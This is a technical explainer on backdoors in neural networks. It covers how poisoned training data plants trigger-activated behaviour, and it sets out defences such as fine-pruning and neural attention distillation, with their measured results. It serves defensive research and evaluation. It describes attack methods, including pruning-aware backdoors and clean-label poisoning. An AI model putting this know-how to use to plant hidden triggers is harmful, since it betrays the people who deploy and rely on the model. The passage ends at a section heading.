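# Removing backdoors from trained neural networks by pruning and fine-tuning: methods and results

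## What a backdoor is and how its removal is measured

A backdoor in a neural network is a hidden behavior that someone plants during training and that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. On other inputs, the network works as its owner expects. The standard example is a traffic-sign classifier from *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) that mistakes stop signs for speed-limit signs when they carry a yellow sticker. It made this error on 90.3% of stickered stop signs, while its average accuracy on ordinary signs was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a network trained without the backdoor. It also classified a photograph of a real stop sign with a Post-it note on it as a speed-limit sign, with 95% confidence.

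Most research on removing backdoors concerns image classifiers, which assign each picture to one of a fixed set of classes. The target class is the one the attacker wants the network to assign to every picture containing the trigger. A defender who has the trained network can try to remove the backdoor by deleting, resetting or retraining the parts that seem unnecessary for processing ordinary inputs. This works only if the backdoor is in those parts, and the defender also needs a way to tell when it is gone.

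### How a backdoor gets in

Attackers usually plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data. The attacker takes some training images, adds the trigger to each, changes their labels to the target class and mixes them back in. The network learns its ordinary task from the untouched images, while the altered ones train it to associate the trigger with the target class. The poisoning rate, which is the share of altered examples, can be tiny. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, assumed an attacker who can add images to a face-recognition dataset but knows neither the network's design nor the rest of the data. About 50 altered images in a dataset of some 600,000 were enough for the attack to succeed more than 90% of the time.

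A stronger attacker controls the training itself, which is possible because many users rent training from a cloud service or download a finished network. *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) assumes an attacker who can add any number of poisoned images, change the training procedure, or set the weights (the network's adjustable numbers) by hand. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a survey of backdoor defenses, adds malicious code in the training software as another route. Adapting a downloaded network to a new task does not reliably remove a backdoor. When Gu and colleagues retrained the last layers of a backdoored American sign classifier on Swedish signs, it classified 74.9% of clean signs correctly but only 61.6% of triggered ones. An honestly trained network's accuracy was 2.5 points lower on the same triggered signs than on clean ones.

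A few attacks recur in the tests of nearly every repair method:

- BadNets, named after the paper by Gu and colleagues, stamps a small fixed patch on the image and changes the label.
- Blended, from Chen and colleagues, mixes a second picture *k* (a Hello Kitty cartoon, for instance) faintly into the whole image *x*, giving α·*k* + (1 − α)·*x* with a small α.
- WaNet, which Nguyen and Tran (2021) designed for an attacker who controls training, bends the image slightly and smoothly and adds nothing to it.
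- SIG, from Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019), in *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption*, lays faint sinusoidal stripes over images that already belong to the target class and leaves their labels alone.

SIG is a clean-label attack, meaning that all the labels in the poisoned dataset are correct. Someone who inspects a dataset poisoned with BadNets, by contrast, can find a bird labelled as a truck. Correct labels make the attack harder, because the network can classify a bird by its wings without relying on the trigger. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, 2019) tried the BadNets patch on target-class images only, and even at 25% poisoning the attack passed 50% success for just one class. The paper then distorted the images slightly before adding the patch, which made their ordinary features harder to use and the patch easier to learn. Barni and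 colleagues instead poisoned more images. On handwritten digits, their success rate fell quickly once they altered less than a fifth of the target class.

The Narcissus attack avoids that drawback by optimizing the trigger to resemble features typical of the target class. In *Narcissus*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) altered 0.05% of Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs, and the trained network then assigned 85.81% of triggered test images to the target class. They argue that the trigger's features are as durable as those of the class, so any attempt to remove them damages accuracy first. If they are right, a repair that looks for parts the network does not need will not find the backdoor.

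### What the defender has

After training, the defender has the network's weights and a small set of trusted images, the clean set, but does not know the trigger or the target class, and often does not know whether there is a backdoor at all. Nearly 60% of the 183 defenses that Abad and colleagues surveyed operate at this stage, and a clean set is a standard assumption throughout. Some methods need images from the original training data. Abad and colleagues call this unrealistic and think a defender would more plausibly have similar images that the network was not trained on. Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, used 500 such images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. They made up 1% of the CIFAR-10 training set and came from a tenth of it that the backdoored networks never saw.

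The repairs work on neurons. A neuron multiplies each output of the previous layer by a weight, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a simple function to produce its activation. The most common function, ReLU, turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. In a convolutional network, the usual kind for images, "neuron" here means one output channel, produced by applying a single filter across the whole image. Pruning switches off chosen neurons or weights by setting them to zero. Fine-tuning trains the finished network further on the clean set, which adjusts the weights without removing any.

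### Which neurons count as unimportant

A defender who prunes needs an order in which to do it, and researchers have proposed several.

Liu and colleagues run clean images through the network, average each neuron's output, and delete neurons starting with the lowest average. Their theory is that a backdoor uses neurons that the ordinary task leaves idle. Mean activation is an old measure for this field, but *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) still includes it among its baselines.

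Weight size is an even simpler criterion because it requires no data. A defender might delete small weights first, since they contribute little to a sum. A defense can also target large weights. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) tests one that clips parameters at a chosen fraction of the largest absolute value in the network, leaving smaller weights unchanged.

Wu and Wang measure how sensitive neurons are to perturbation. They multiply each neuron's weights by 1 + δ and its bias by 1 + ξ, keep δ and ξ within a fixed budget, and search for the values that most reduce performance on clean images. Backdoored networks failed at smaller budgets than a clean network did, and most of their errors were predictions of the target class, although no image contained a trigger. Wu and Wang therefore prune the most sensitive neurons.

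Another approach watches how weights move when the network forgets. *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes* (2024) trains a backdoored network to do badly on clean data, a step known as clean unlearning, and adds up the absolute changes in each neuron's weights:

NWC of neuron *k* = Σᵢ |θᵢ after unlearning − θᵢ before|

The neurons that change most in clean unlearning also tend to matter when the network unlearns the poisoned data. Removing them costs clean accuracy.

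These measures can rank the same neuron very differently. Suppose a neuron receives a weighted input of 2.0 from a typical clean image and has a bias of −2.0. These sum to zero, so the neuron doesn't activate and ranks last by mean activation. With perturbations of up to 40%, the budget Wu and Wang normally use, the weighted input can rise to 2.8 and the bias can shrink to −1.2, which gives an activation of 1.6. If the neuron feeds the target class, this pushes the clean image toward that class, and the neuron ranks near the top by sensitivity. Mean activation would mark it for deletion because clean inputs don't activate it, and sensitivity would mark it because perturbing it lowers clean accuracy. Its weights may be average in size, so a defender who deleted small weights would probably leave it in place.

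A backdoor can also use neurons that are active on clean images. *Temporal Poisoning* (2026) planted clean-label backdoors in spiking networks, whose neurons communicate in pulses, then pruned neurons from one layer, starting with those that fired least on clean images, until clean accuracy had fallen by four points. Attack success was unchanged in three of the test settings and fell by at most 28 points in the others. The largest falls varied so much between runs that the paper attributes them to chance. It explains the backdoor's survival by saying that the network had to learn the trigger with the same neurons it used for clean images. The experiment left out the fine-tuning that normally follows pruning, so it tests the ranking of neurons rather than a full repair. Whether a backdoor occupies "low-importance" parameters therefore depends on the attack and on how importance is measured.

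### Attack success rate and clean accuracy

Researchers judge a repair by two numbers. Write *f* for the network, *x* for an image, *y* for its true class, *t* for the target class and *T*(*x*) for the image with the trigger added. Turner and colleagues define the attack success rate (ASR) as a probability over test images outside the target class:

ASR = Pr[ *f*(*T*(*x*)) = *t*, given that *y* ≠ *t* ]

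Clean accuracy = Pr[ *f*(*x*) = *y* ]

The condition *y* ≠ *t* excludes test images that belong to the target class. With ten equally large classes, these are a tenth of the test set, and if they were included, a network with no backdoor would score close to 10% just by classifying them correctly.

Some attacks have no target class and only aim to make the network wrong whenever the trigger appears. For these, Liu and colleagues use the share of accuracy that the trigger destroys:

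Untargeted ASR = 1 − (accuracy on triggered inputs ÷ accuracy on clean inputs)

Gu and colleagues trained a sign classifier of this kind. Its accuracy was 86.4% on clean signs and 1.3% on triggered ones, an untargeted attack success rate (ASR) of 98.5%.

In a hypothetical test set of 10,000 images in ten equal classes, 9,000 images lie outside the target class. Before the repair, the model assigns 8,955 of those 9,000 to the target class when the trigger is added. After the repair, it assigns 450, so the attack success rate falls from 99.5% to 5%. Clean accuracy falls from 93.0% to 91.5%, which means 150 more mistakes on the 10,000 clean images.

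| Network | Triggered images sent to the target class | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 8,955 of 9,000 | 99.5% | 93.0% |
| After repair | 450 of 9,000 | 5.0% | 91.5% |
| Ruined: gives every image the same non-target class | 0 of 9,000 | 0% | 10.0% |

Evaluating a defense requires both clean accuracy and ASR, because clean accuracy alone would favor a network that nobody has repaired, and ASR alone would favor one that the repair has ruined. Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) note in *TARE* that a defense can pass a test that requires only a low remaining ASR by destroying the model. When *Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning* (2026) pruned three object detectors heavily enough to bring ASR below 50%, their ordinary performance also collapsed, and the paper attributes the fall in ASR to that collapse. Yet many papers report only one of the two measures.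 In the survey by Abad and colleagues, about 80% of the defenses from security conferences were reported with an ASR and about 39% with a clean accuracy; at AI conferences the shares were 65% and 48%. When both measures are available, a benchmark may combine them into one rating, which creates other problems.

A network with no backdoor can also have an ASR above zero, so an ASR of 5% does not mean that 5% of the backdoor is left. Some of a clean network's mistakes fall in the target class. If a network is wrong on 7% of images and spreads its errors evenly over nine wrong classes, it assigns about 0.8% of the images outside the target class to that class without any trigger. The trigger can add to this by making the image harder to recognize. In experiments by Gu and colleagues, the accuracy of an honestly trained sign classifier dropped from 90.0% to 82.0% when the signs carried the sticker,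 an untargeted "attack success" of 8.9% on a network that had no backdoor.

Xu and colleagues measured this floor on CIFAR-10 with control networks whose training data included at most ten poisoned images, few enough that they treat the networks as never poisoned. The controls scored between 0.6% and 4.5%. On the invented test set that would be 54 to 405 images, and the upper figure is close to the 450 that remained after the repair. No control scored higher because Xu and colleagues accepted only networks that scored below 5%. They rejected one network trained with ten Blended images, which scored 11–16%, compared with 2–3% for networks trained with none, so even ten images can raise the score.

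### What the defender cannot measure

Computing an ASR requires putting the trigger on test images, which researchers can do because they planted the backdoor themselves. A real defender doesn't have the trigger and can measure only clean accuracy, which a backdoor barely changes. In the single-target digit-recognition attacks that Gu and colleagues ran, the error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points. Clean accuracy is also imprecise when the clean set is small. An accuracy of 93% measured on 500 images has a standard error of about 1.1 points, so the 1.5-point loss in the invented example could easily go unnoticed.

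Liu and colleagues found that the backdoor fails once enough of the network has been pruned, but they point out that a defender can't locate that point without knowing the backdoor. They stop pruning when clean accuracy has dropped by more than 4%. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* allows a drop of 5%, and *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* prunes as much as it can while clean performance stays within 2.5% of the baseline. These rules limit the damage to the network, but they don't measure whether the backdoor is gone.

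Some published results rely on information a defender would not have. Xu and colleagues note that BackdoorBench, a widely used benchmark of attacks and defenses, sets the pruning threshold for Wu and Wang's method using attack success on the test set. They call this an oracle, since no defender could do it. The resulting score shows how the method performs at the best available setting rather than at the one a defender would have picked.

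Wu and Wang suggest partly avoiding the problem by planting a known backdoor in one's own network, tuning the method on that network, and using the same settings on the suspect one. The value they chose on BadNets also worked against Blended. But both attacks add a fixed pattern and change the labels, so the result gives little assurance about attacks that do neither.

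## Fine-pruning: deleting neurons that clean inputs leave inactive

Liu and colleagues introduced the idea of repairing a backdoored network by deleting neurons that ordinary inputs don't use. Their 2018 method, fine-pruning, first prunes the network and then fine-tunes it on clean data. In their own tests, it removed two of three backdoors almost completely. Researchers still test new attacks against fine-pruning, and it mostly performs much worse in results from 2025 and 2026.

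### The spare-capacity premise

Liu and colleagues infer that a backdoored network had spare capacity, because it learns a second task without getting noticeably worse at its first. Gu and colleagues had already found neurons that stay inactive on clean images and fire when the trigger appears. To check this on other networks, Liu and colleagues averaged each neuron's activation in the last convolutional layer, separately over clean and triggered inputs. In a face-recognition network, some neurons that were quiet on clean faces were clearly active on triggered ones. Liu and colleagues call a neuron dormant when its output is zero.

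If the backdoor depends on dormant neurons, a defender can delete them with little loss of accuracy on clean inputs. Spare capacity gives a network room for a backdoor, but training doesn't necessarily put the backdoor in separate neurons. Liu and colleagues later built networks in which the backdoor shared neurons with the processing of clean inputs.

They tested the method on three backdoored networks:

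- The face network identifies 1,283 people. When someone wears a particular pair of sunglasses, it identifies them as one person whom the attacker has chosen. Its clean accuracy was 97.8% and its attack success rate (ASR) was 100%.
- The speech network recognizes spoken digits. A noise pattern makes it report the next digit up, so the attacker's target depends on the input. Its clean accuracy was 99% and its ASR was 77%.
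- The traffic-sign network finds signs in photographs and sorts them into three types. A Post-it note makes it choose either of the wrong types. Its clean accuracy was 85% and its untargeted ASR was 99.2%.

### Pruning from the least active neuron upward

The procedure has five steps:

1. Run the clean set through the network and record the average activation of each neuron in the last convolutional layer.
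2. Delete the neuron with the lowest average.
3. Measure clean accuracy again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until accuracy has fallen by more than a set limit, which was 4% in these experiments.
5. Fine-tune the remaining network on the clean set.

Liu and colleagues prune only the last convolutional layer because neurons there respond to fewer, more specific features, so deleting them changes the network's behavior more. The first four steps take little compute because they only run the network, without training it.

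Pruning goes through roughly three phases. In a hypothetical layer of ten neurons, six do nothing for any input, two respond mainly to the trigger, and two recognize ordinary features. Deleting the first six changes neither clean accuracy nor ASR. Deleting the next two disables the backdoor and leaves clean accuracy almost intact. Deleting the ninth lowers clean accuracy by more than the defender allows, so the defender stops.

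The real networks behaved similarly. ASR stayed high until between 68% and 82% of the layer's neurons had been pruned, then collapsed while clean accuracy was still close to its original level. By the time clean accuracy had fallen by 4%, pruning alone had reduced ASR from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for speech and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs.

Because the backdoor collapsed so late, a cautious defender who deleted half the layer would have seen no loss of accuracy, but wouldn't have weakened the backdoor. The backdoor neurons may have responded weakly to clean inputs and therefore ranked a little higher than the idle ones. If both kinds had averaged exactly zero on clean inputs, the ranking couldn't have separated them, and the defender would have deleted some of each from the start. Alternatively, the backdoor may have had enough neurons to keep working until most of them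 were gone.

### Why fine-tuning alone can miss the backdoor

Fine-tuning seems easier than pruning because it doesn't require deciding which neurons to delete. It is also much faster than training from scratch. Liu and colleagues report that fine-tuning their networks took minutes on high-end hardware, whereas training a large network such as AlexNet can take days.

The difficulty is that training changes a weight only if the weight affects the loss, which is the measure of error that training tries to reduce. Write *x*ⱼ for the input that a neuron receives through weight *w*ⱼ, *z* for its weighted sum including the bias, and *a* = ReLU(*z*) for its activation. For a loss *L*, the gradient for one of its incoming weights is

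∂*L*/∂*w*ⱼ = (∂*L*/∂*a*) · ReLU′(*z*) · *x*ⱼ

When *z* is negative, the slope ReLU′(*z*) is zero, so the whole product is zero. The gradient for an outgoing weight is also zero because its factor *a* is zero. Suppose the weighted input from clean images is 1.5 and the bias is −2.0. The sum is −0.5, so the neuron outputs zero, and fine-tuning on those images does not change its weights. If the trigger raises the weighted input to 5.0, the neuron still outputs 3.0, as it did before fine-tuning.

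According to Liu and colleagues, pruning and fine-tuning therefore compensate for each other's weaknesses. Pruning deletes the neurons with almost no gradient on clean data first, and fine-tuning then recovers the accuracy lost to pruning. The table gives the ASR after each repair, with clean accuracy in brackets. The pruning-aware attack is a second version of each backdoor, designed to survive pruning.

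| Network and attack | No repair | Fine-tuning only | Fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, ordinary attack | 100% (97.8%) | 0% (97.8%) | 0% (97.8%) |
| Speech, ordinary attack | 77.0% (99.0%) | 43.5% (99.0%) | 2.0% (98.8%) |
| Traffic signs, ordinary attack | 99.1% (84.9%) | 92.1% (85.7%) | 28.8% (87.3%) |
| Faces, pruning-aware attack | 99.8% (97.4%) | 0% (97.8%) | 0% (97.7%) |
| Speech, pruning-aware attack | 78.0% (98.8%) | 52.0% (98.8%) | 0% (98.6%) |
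| Traffic signs, pruning-aware attack | 89.9% (82.0%) | 41.9% (87.2%) | 36.6% (87.4%) |

Fine-pruning never lowered clean accuracy by more than 0.2 points, and it raised it on traffic signs. Against the ordinary attacks, the speech and traffic-sign results fit the gradient argument fairly well, since fine-tuning alone left much of the backdoor in place and worked much better after pruning.

The face network is an exception. Fine-tuning alone reduced its ASR from 100% to 0%, even though Liu and colleagues had used its dormant neurons to illustrate their premise. Some clean faces may have activated those neurons slightly, which would give them a gradient. Fine-tuning may also have changed later layers, so that the neurons still fired but no longer determined the output. Either way, a low average activation on clean data doesn't necessarily prevent fine-tuning from changing a neuron or its effect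 on the output.

The 28.8% ASR that remained on traffic signs is harder to interpret than a targeted ASR, because any mistake on a stickered sign counts as a success for the attacker. By this definition, accuracy on triggered signs was about 62% (87.3% × (1 − 0.288)), up from less than 1% before the repair. The Post-it note still reduced the network's accuracy far more than the sticker reduced that of the honestly trained classifier of Gu and colleagues.

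### When clean and triggered inputs use the same neurons

An attacker who controls training and expects the defender to prune can train the network so that clean and triggered inputs activate the same neurons, leaving the rest of the layer inactive. A defender who starts with the least active neurons then deletes ones that the backdoor doesn't use, and clean accuracy falls before the backdoor stops working. Liu and colleagues call this a pruning-aware attack.

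Pruning alone failed against this attack on all three networks. For faces, ASR fell only after clean accuracy had dropped below 23%. For speech, lowering ASR to 13% reduced clean accuracy by 55%, compared with 4% under the ordinary attack. For traffic signs, ASR stayed high even as the network deteriorated.

These results refute the strong version of the dormant-neuron premise, at least when the attacker controls training, because they show that a backdoor can work without any neuron of its own. Liu and colleagues point out that a backdoor could suppress neurons that clean inputs activate, or depend on how strongly a neuron fires, since a ReLU neuron can output any positive number. A neuron's mean activation on clean data does not show how it responds to a trigger.

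Pruning can also start with the neurons that respond most strongly. In *Defending against Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2019) compared activations in a traffic-sign classifier with and without the trigger and found that the trigger raised the largest activation values most clearly. They therefore deleted neurons with very high activations, lowering the cutoff step by step. At a cutoff of 7, ASR had fallen from 81.6% to 48.4% and clean accuracy from 96.9% to 95.2%. Lowering the cutoff to 6 reduced ASR by another 5.4 points, to 43.0%, but also reduced clean accuracy by 3.8 points, to 91.4%. Strong activation helped locate the backdoor in this network but didn't isolate it either. The experiment covered only one network and one kind of trigger.

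Fine-tuning can help against a pruning-aware attack because the neurons that carry the backdoor are also active on clean inputs. They therefore receive gradients during fine-tuning, which changes their weights and may disrupt the backdoor. Consistent with this, fine-tuning alone in the traffic-sign experiments reduced ASR by 48 points under the pruning-aware attack but by only 7 points under the ordinary one.

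The speech results show that Liu and colleagues' explanation for why combining pruning with fine-tuning works is incomplete. Under the pruning-aware attack, fine-tuning alone left an ASR of 52.0%, more than the 43.5% it left under the ordinary attack. Pruning before fine-tuning reduced the ASR to zero, even though pruning should have removed only neurons that the backdoor didn't use. Liu and colleagues write that fine-tuning and fine-pruning work equally well against a pruning-aware attacker, which holds for faces and roughly for traffic signs, but not for speech.

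### Choosing a repair before knowing the attack

A defender has to choose a repair without knowing which attack the network contains. Liu and colleagues treat this as a game. They define the defender's utility as clean accuracy minus ASR, and the attacker gains whatever the defender loses. For the ordinary attack on the speech network, the calculation is

Fine-tuning: 0.990 − 0.435 = 0.555

Fine-pruning: 0.988 − 0.020 = 0.968

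An unrepaired network scores 0.990 − 0.770 = 0.220. The full matrix for speech also includes the pruning-aware attack:

| Defender's choice | Ordinary attack | Pruning-aware attack | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.555 | 0.468 | 0.468 |
| Fine-pruning | 0.968 | 0.986 | 0.968 |

Fine-pruning scores higher in both columns, so it is the better choice for the defender whatever the attacker does. For traffic signs, the same calculation gives worst cases of 0.508 for fine-pruning and −0.064 for fine-tuning. The negative score means that the attack success rate exceeded clean accuracy. For faces, the two methods score within 0.001 of each other.

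Liu and colleagues add that an attacker who expects fine-tuning should use the ordinary attack. This is right for traffic signs, but in their matrix for speech recognition, a defender who fine-tunes has lower utility against the pruning-aware attack than against the ordinary one. This discrepancy does not change the recommendation to use fine-pruning.

The matrix gives a point of clean accuracy the same weight as a point of ASR, although someone who runs a face-recognition lock may care far more about ASR. It also includes only two options for the attacker, neither of which targets the fine-tuning step. A backdoor designed to survive both pruning and fine-tuning would require a third column, whose values can't be predicted from the matrix.

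### Tests on newer networks and attacks

All three networks in the 2018 experiments were convolutional and used ReLU, and Liu and colleagues warned that fine-pruning might not carry over to other designs. It has also done worse on image classifiers. In the 2021 tests of neural attention distillation, a later repair method, fine-pruning left an average attack success rate of 67%. Several papers from 2025 and 2026 report tests of fine-pruning or its pruning step on very different networks.

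The most detailed results come from *Backdoor Attacks on Discrete Graph Diffusion Models* (2025), in which Wang, Karim and colleagues planted a backdoor in a model that generates molecules. The model starts from random noise and turns it step by step into a graph of atoms and bonds. Normally, nearly all of its molecules obey the rules of chemistry, but when the attacker activates the backdoor, it generates invalid ones. ASR here is the share of invalid molecules among those generated with the backdoor active.

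Wang and colleagues measured average activations on five batches of clean molecules, deleted the least active neurons and fine-tuned the model for five passes over clean data. They repeated this with different amounts of pruning. The last column of the table below is derived from the column before it.

| Neurons pruned | ASR | Valid molecules without the trigger | Invalid molecules without the trigger |
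|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 97% | 3% |
| 10% | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| 20% | 67% | 97% | 3% |
| 30% | 54% | 86% | 14% |
| 40% | 47% | 55% | 45% |

A defender who tolerated a loss of four points would accept the model with 20% of its neurons pruned and reject the one with 30%. The accepted model would still produce invalid molecules two times out of three when the attacker activated the backdoor. These results show nothing like the second phase that Liu and colleagues described, in which ASR collapses while ordinary performance holds. Pruning up to 20% of the neurons did weaken the backdoor without measurably reducing ordinary performance, so part of the backdoor probably depended on neurons that the ordinary task didn't need. But ordinary performance began to fall long before the backdoor was gone.

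In the last row of the table, 47% of the molecules were invalid with the trigger and 45% without it, so activating the backdoor added only two points. Wang and colleagues treat the 47% as a sign that the attack survives even heavy pruning, but the backdoor may well have been almost gone, along with the model's usefulness. At 20% pruning, the gap was 64 points, which damage to the model can't explain.

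Fine-tuning alone barely weakened this backdoor. After 100 more passes over the clean training data, which is much larger than the usual small clean set, ASR fell from 100% to 99%. On two datasets of larger molecules, it fell from 87% to 82% and from 85% to 82%.

Backdoors have also proved difficult to remove from object detectors, which locate and name several objects in a picture. *Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning* compared its own method with four simpler repairs (fine-tuning, pruning, fine-pruning, and a modified form of fine-tuning). The best of the four left a median ASR of 94.5% on everyday photographs, using 500 clean images, and 65.3% on street scenes with traffic signs, using 100. The paper's own method left 16.3% and 3.7%. Such comparisons tend to favor the new method, but more careful tuning of the simpler repairs probably wouldn't fix a median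 as high as 94.5%. The paper also notes that most pruning defenses rely on the channels of a convolutional network, and that transformers, which are now common in detectors, don't divide up in the same way.

In an image-classification transformer, *DF-LoGiT* (2026) reached the accuracy limit after pruning 3.49% of the hidden neurons across all layers, and ASR was still at least 92.5% after fine-tuning. The 3.49% isn't directly comparable with the 68–82% that Liu and colleagues reported, because they pruned a single layer. Still, it suggests that activation-based pruning can run out of expendable neurons very early.

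Fine-pruning still works in some cases. *CatBack* (2025) pruned up to 90% of the neurons in the feed-forward layers of two transformers for tabular data. In one of them, this removed the backdoor on smaller two-class tasks but not on a large dataset. The paper's tentative explanation is that simple tasks occupy fewer neurons than complicated ones, which would make the amount of spare capacity depend on the task. This would also help explain why the method looked so good in 2018 on a network that distinguished only ten digits, although the results for the face network, which distinguished 1,283 people, fit the explanation poorly.

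*Benign on Label, Malicious by Design* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that, in ordinary image classifiers, pruning clearly reduced the attack success rate of an active clean-label backdoor only when it also substantially reduced clean accuracy.

Liu and colleagues expect fine-tuning to disrupt a backdoor that pruning has missed, because the neurons it shares with clean inputs have a gradient on clean data. *Temporal Poisoning*, which tested pruning without fine-tuning, instead predicts that fine-tuning would restore clean accuracy and leave the backdoor intact. This is what happened with the transformer in *DF-LoGiT*. Fine-tuning raised its clean accuracy from 74.4% to 79.6%, slightly above its level before pruning, and the attack kept working.

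Both outcomes are possible because a gradient guarantees only that the weights can change. Clean images contain no trigger, so the clean loss doesn't directly penalize the network's response to one. If some weights close to the attacker's perform well on clean images and still contain the backdoor, fine-tuning can end at them. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule this out. They suggest adding random noise to the weights before fine-tuning, which would move the network further from the attacker's weights. Enough noise would certainly remove the backdoor, but the defender would then in effect be training the network from scratch. They leave open how much noise would be enough.

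## Neural attention distillation: training the model to attend like a cleaner copy

Neural attention distillation (NAD) fine-tunes the network on clean images with an extra loss term that penalizes it when its internal activations on those images are distributed differently from a reference copy's. In *Neural Attention Distillation*, which introduced the method, Li, Lyu and colleagues (2021) reduced the average ASR over six attacks from 99.04% to 7.22%. Other researchers who reran the method have reported both better and much worse results.

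Distillation means training one network, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. Its original purpose was to compress a large network into a small one. Huo and Wolter (2025), in *NT-ML*, call neural attention distillation (NAD) the first method to use distillation against backdoors.

### Making a teacher from the backdoored network

The repair has five steps:

1. Copy the backdoored network and fine-tune the copy on the clean set. Li and colleagues did this for ten passes over the data. The copy becomes the teacher.
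2. Freeze the teacher's weights.
3. Feed the same clean images to the teacher and to the original backdoored network, which is the student, and compute an attention map for each at several depths.
4. Train the student to classify the images correctly and to bring its attention maps closer to the teacher's.
5. Stop after a few passes, when accuracy on held-out clean images no longer improves, and keep the student.

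An attention map here is a summary of where in the image a layer is active. A convolutional layer with *C* channels produces *C* grids of numbers, one for each channel. The attention operator merges them into a single grid by adding up the channels at each position:

A(*F*) = Σᵢ |*F*ᵢ|ᵖ

*F*ᵢ is the grid of channel *i*, and the power *p* applies to each entry separately. Li and colleagues normally used *p* = 2.

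The distance between the teacher's map and the student's at layer *l* is

*D*ₗ = ‖ A(*F*_teacher) / ‖A(*F*_teacher)‖₂ − A(*F*_student) / ‖A(*F*_student)‖₂ ‖₂

where ‖·‖₂ is the square root of the sum of a grid's squared entries. Dividing each map by its own length removes differences in overall strength, so *D*ₗ depends only on how the activity is spread across the image. It lies between 0, for identical patterns, and √2, for patterns with no active position in common.

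The total loss, averaged over the clean images, is

*L* = cross-entropy + β · Σₗ *D*ₗ

Cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, is low when the network gives the correct class a high probability. The number β sets how much the attention maps count. In these experiments, the sum covered three maps, one after each of the network's three main groups of layers.

NAD keeps every weight in the network, and training can change any of them to bring the activations closer to the teacher's. Because it neither removes neurons nor identifies those with low importance, its success doesn't show that a backdoor is stored in parameters that are unnecessary for the clean task.

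### An example with two channels

Suppose a layer has two channels, each producing a 2×2 grid. On some clean image, channel 1 of the student is moderately active everywhere, while channel 2 is strongly active in one corner only:

| Position | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Map with *p* = 1 | Map with *p* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Top right | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Bottom left | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
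| Bottom right | 2 | 6 | 8 | 40 |

Squaring raises the bottom-right corner's share of the map from 8 of 14 units (57%) to 40 of 52 (77%), and channel 2 supplies 36 of those 40.

Suppose the teacher is identical except that fine-tuning has lowered channel 2 from 6 to 2 in that corner. Its maps are (2, 2, 2, 4) without squaring and (4, 4, 4, 8) with it. The distance between student and teacher is about 0.30 without squaring and 0.54 with it, so squaring gives the student a stronger incentive to reduce the corner's relative activity. The student could do this by weakening channel 2 there or by becoming more active elsewhere, because the map doesn't record which channel produced the activity.

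If channel 2 responded only to the trigger, its output on this image would be zero in both networks, and so would the distance. Li and colleagues argue that a neuron can receive a gradient from the attention map even when clean data do not activate it, because the map combines all the channels. When *p* = 2, this can't be right for a neuron whose output is exactly zero, because the slope of *a*² at zero is zero. The argument could hold for neurons that clean images activate weakly. Training may also affect an inactive neuron indirectly, by changing earlier layers that feed it.

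Merging the channels seems to matter a great deal. When Li and colleagues had the student match the teacher's raw activations channel by channel, the BadNets patch attack still succeeded 98.44% of the time, compared with 3.81% when the student matched attention maps. They suggest that the trigger's effect is spread over many channels and that summing combines it. Another possible reason is that the teacher started from the student's own weights, so its channels probably still behave much like the student's on clean images. Matching each channel may therefore keep the student close to the attacker's network.

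The comparison of operators also gives a rough idea of how much results vary by chance. Averaging over channels instead of summing only divides the map by *C*, and normalization cancels that factor, so both versions have the same loss. Yet with *p* = 1, the ASR after five passes was 12.28% with averaging and 6.89% with summing. Differences of a few points between single runs may therefore be due to chance.

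### Why a teacher that keeps part of the backdoor can help

The teacher is a fine-tuned copy of the backdoored model, and fine-tuning alone often fails to remove a backdoor. In the main experiments by Li and colleagues, fine-tuning alone left an attack success rate (ASR) of 75.08% on the label-consistent attack of Turner and colleagues, while neural attention distillation (NAD), using a teacher made in much the same way, left 9.18%.

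One reason is that the student trains only on clean images, so it copies the teacher's pattern of activity on those images and can't directly copy its response to a triggered one. According to Li and colleagues, fine-tuning has already weakened the trigger's effect in the teacher and strengthened the neurons that recognize ordinary features. The student starts with the backdoor at full strength, but the teacher's activity patterns guide it in addition to its own training on clean data.

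Li and colleagues also trained teachers from scratch on the clean set, so these teachers had no backdoor. Against BadNets, using such a teacher with the same design as the student reduced the ASR to 4.55%, almost the same as the 4.77% with the fine-tuned teacher. But clean accuracy fell from 85.65% to 74.53%, compared with 81.17% for the fine-tuned teacher. A network trained on only 5% of the data is a poor classifier (this one reached 61.21%), and the student inherits some of its weaknesses. Any part of the backdoor that remained in the fine-tuned teacher apparently did little harm, and the student benefited from that teacher's better performance on the ordinary task.

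When Li and colleagues continued distillation for 20 passes, the student overfitted to the partly cleaned teacher. They recommend stopping at about the fifth pass, when clean accuracy levels off, which a defender can observe. Repeating the whole distillation five times didn't help either, and sometimes raised ASR by 2%.

Some of the benefit may come just from disrupting the network's weights. With the squared operator, the first pass reduced clean accuracy on BadNets from 85.86% to 47.25% and ASR from 100% to 1.36%. By the fifth pass, accuracy had recovered to 81.55%, while ASR had risen only to 4.21%. A strong attention penalty may move the network far from the attacker's weights, and training on clean images may then restore its performance on the ordinary task. Liu and colleagues had proposed adding random noise before fine-tuning for a similar reason.

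### Results on six attacks

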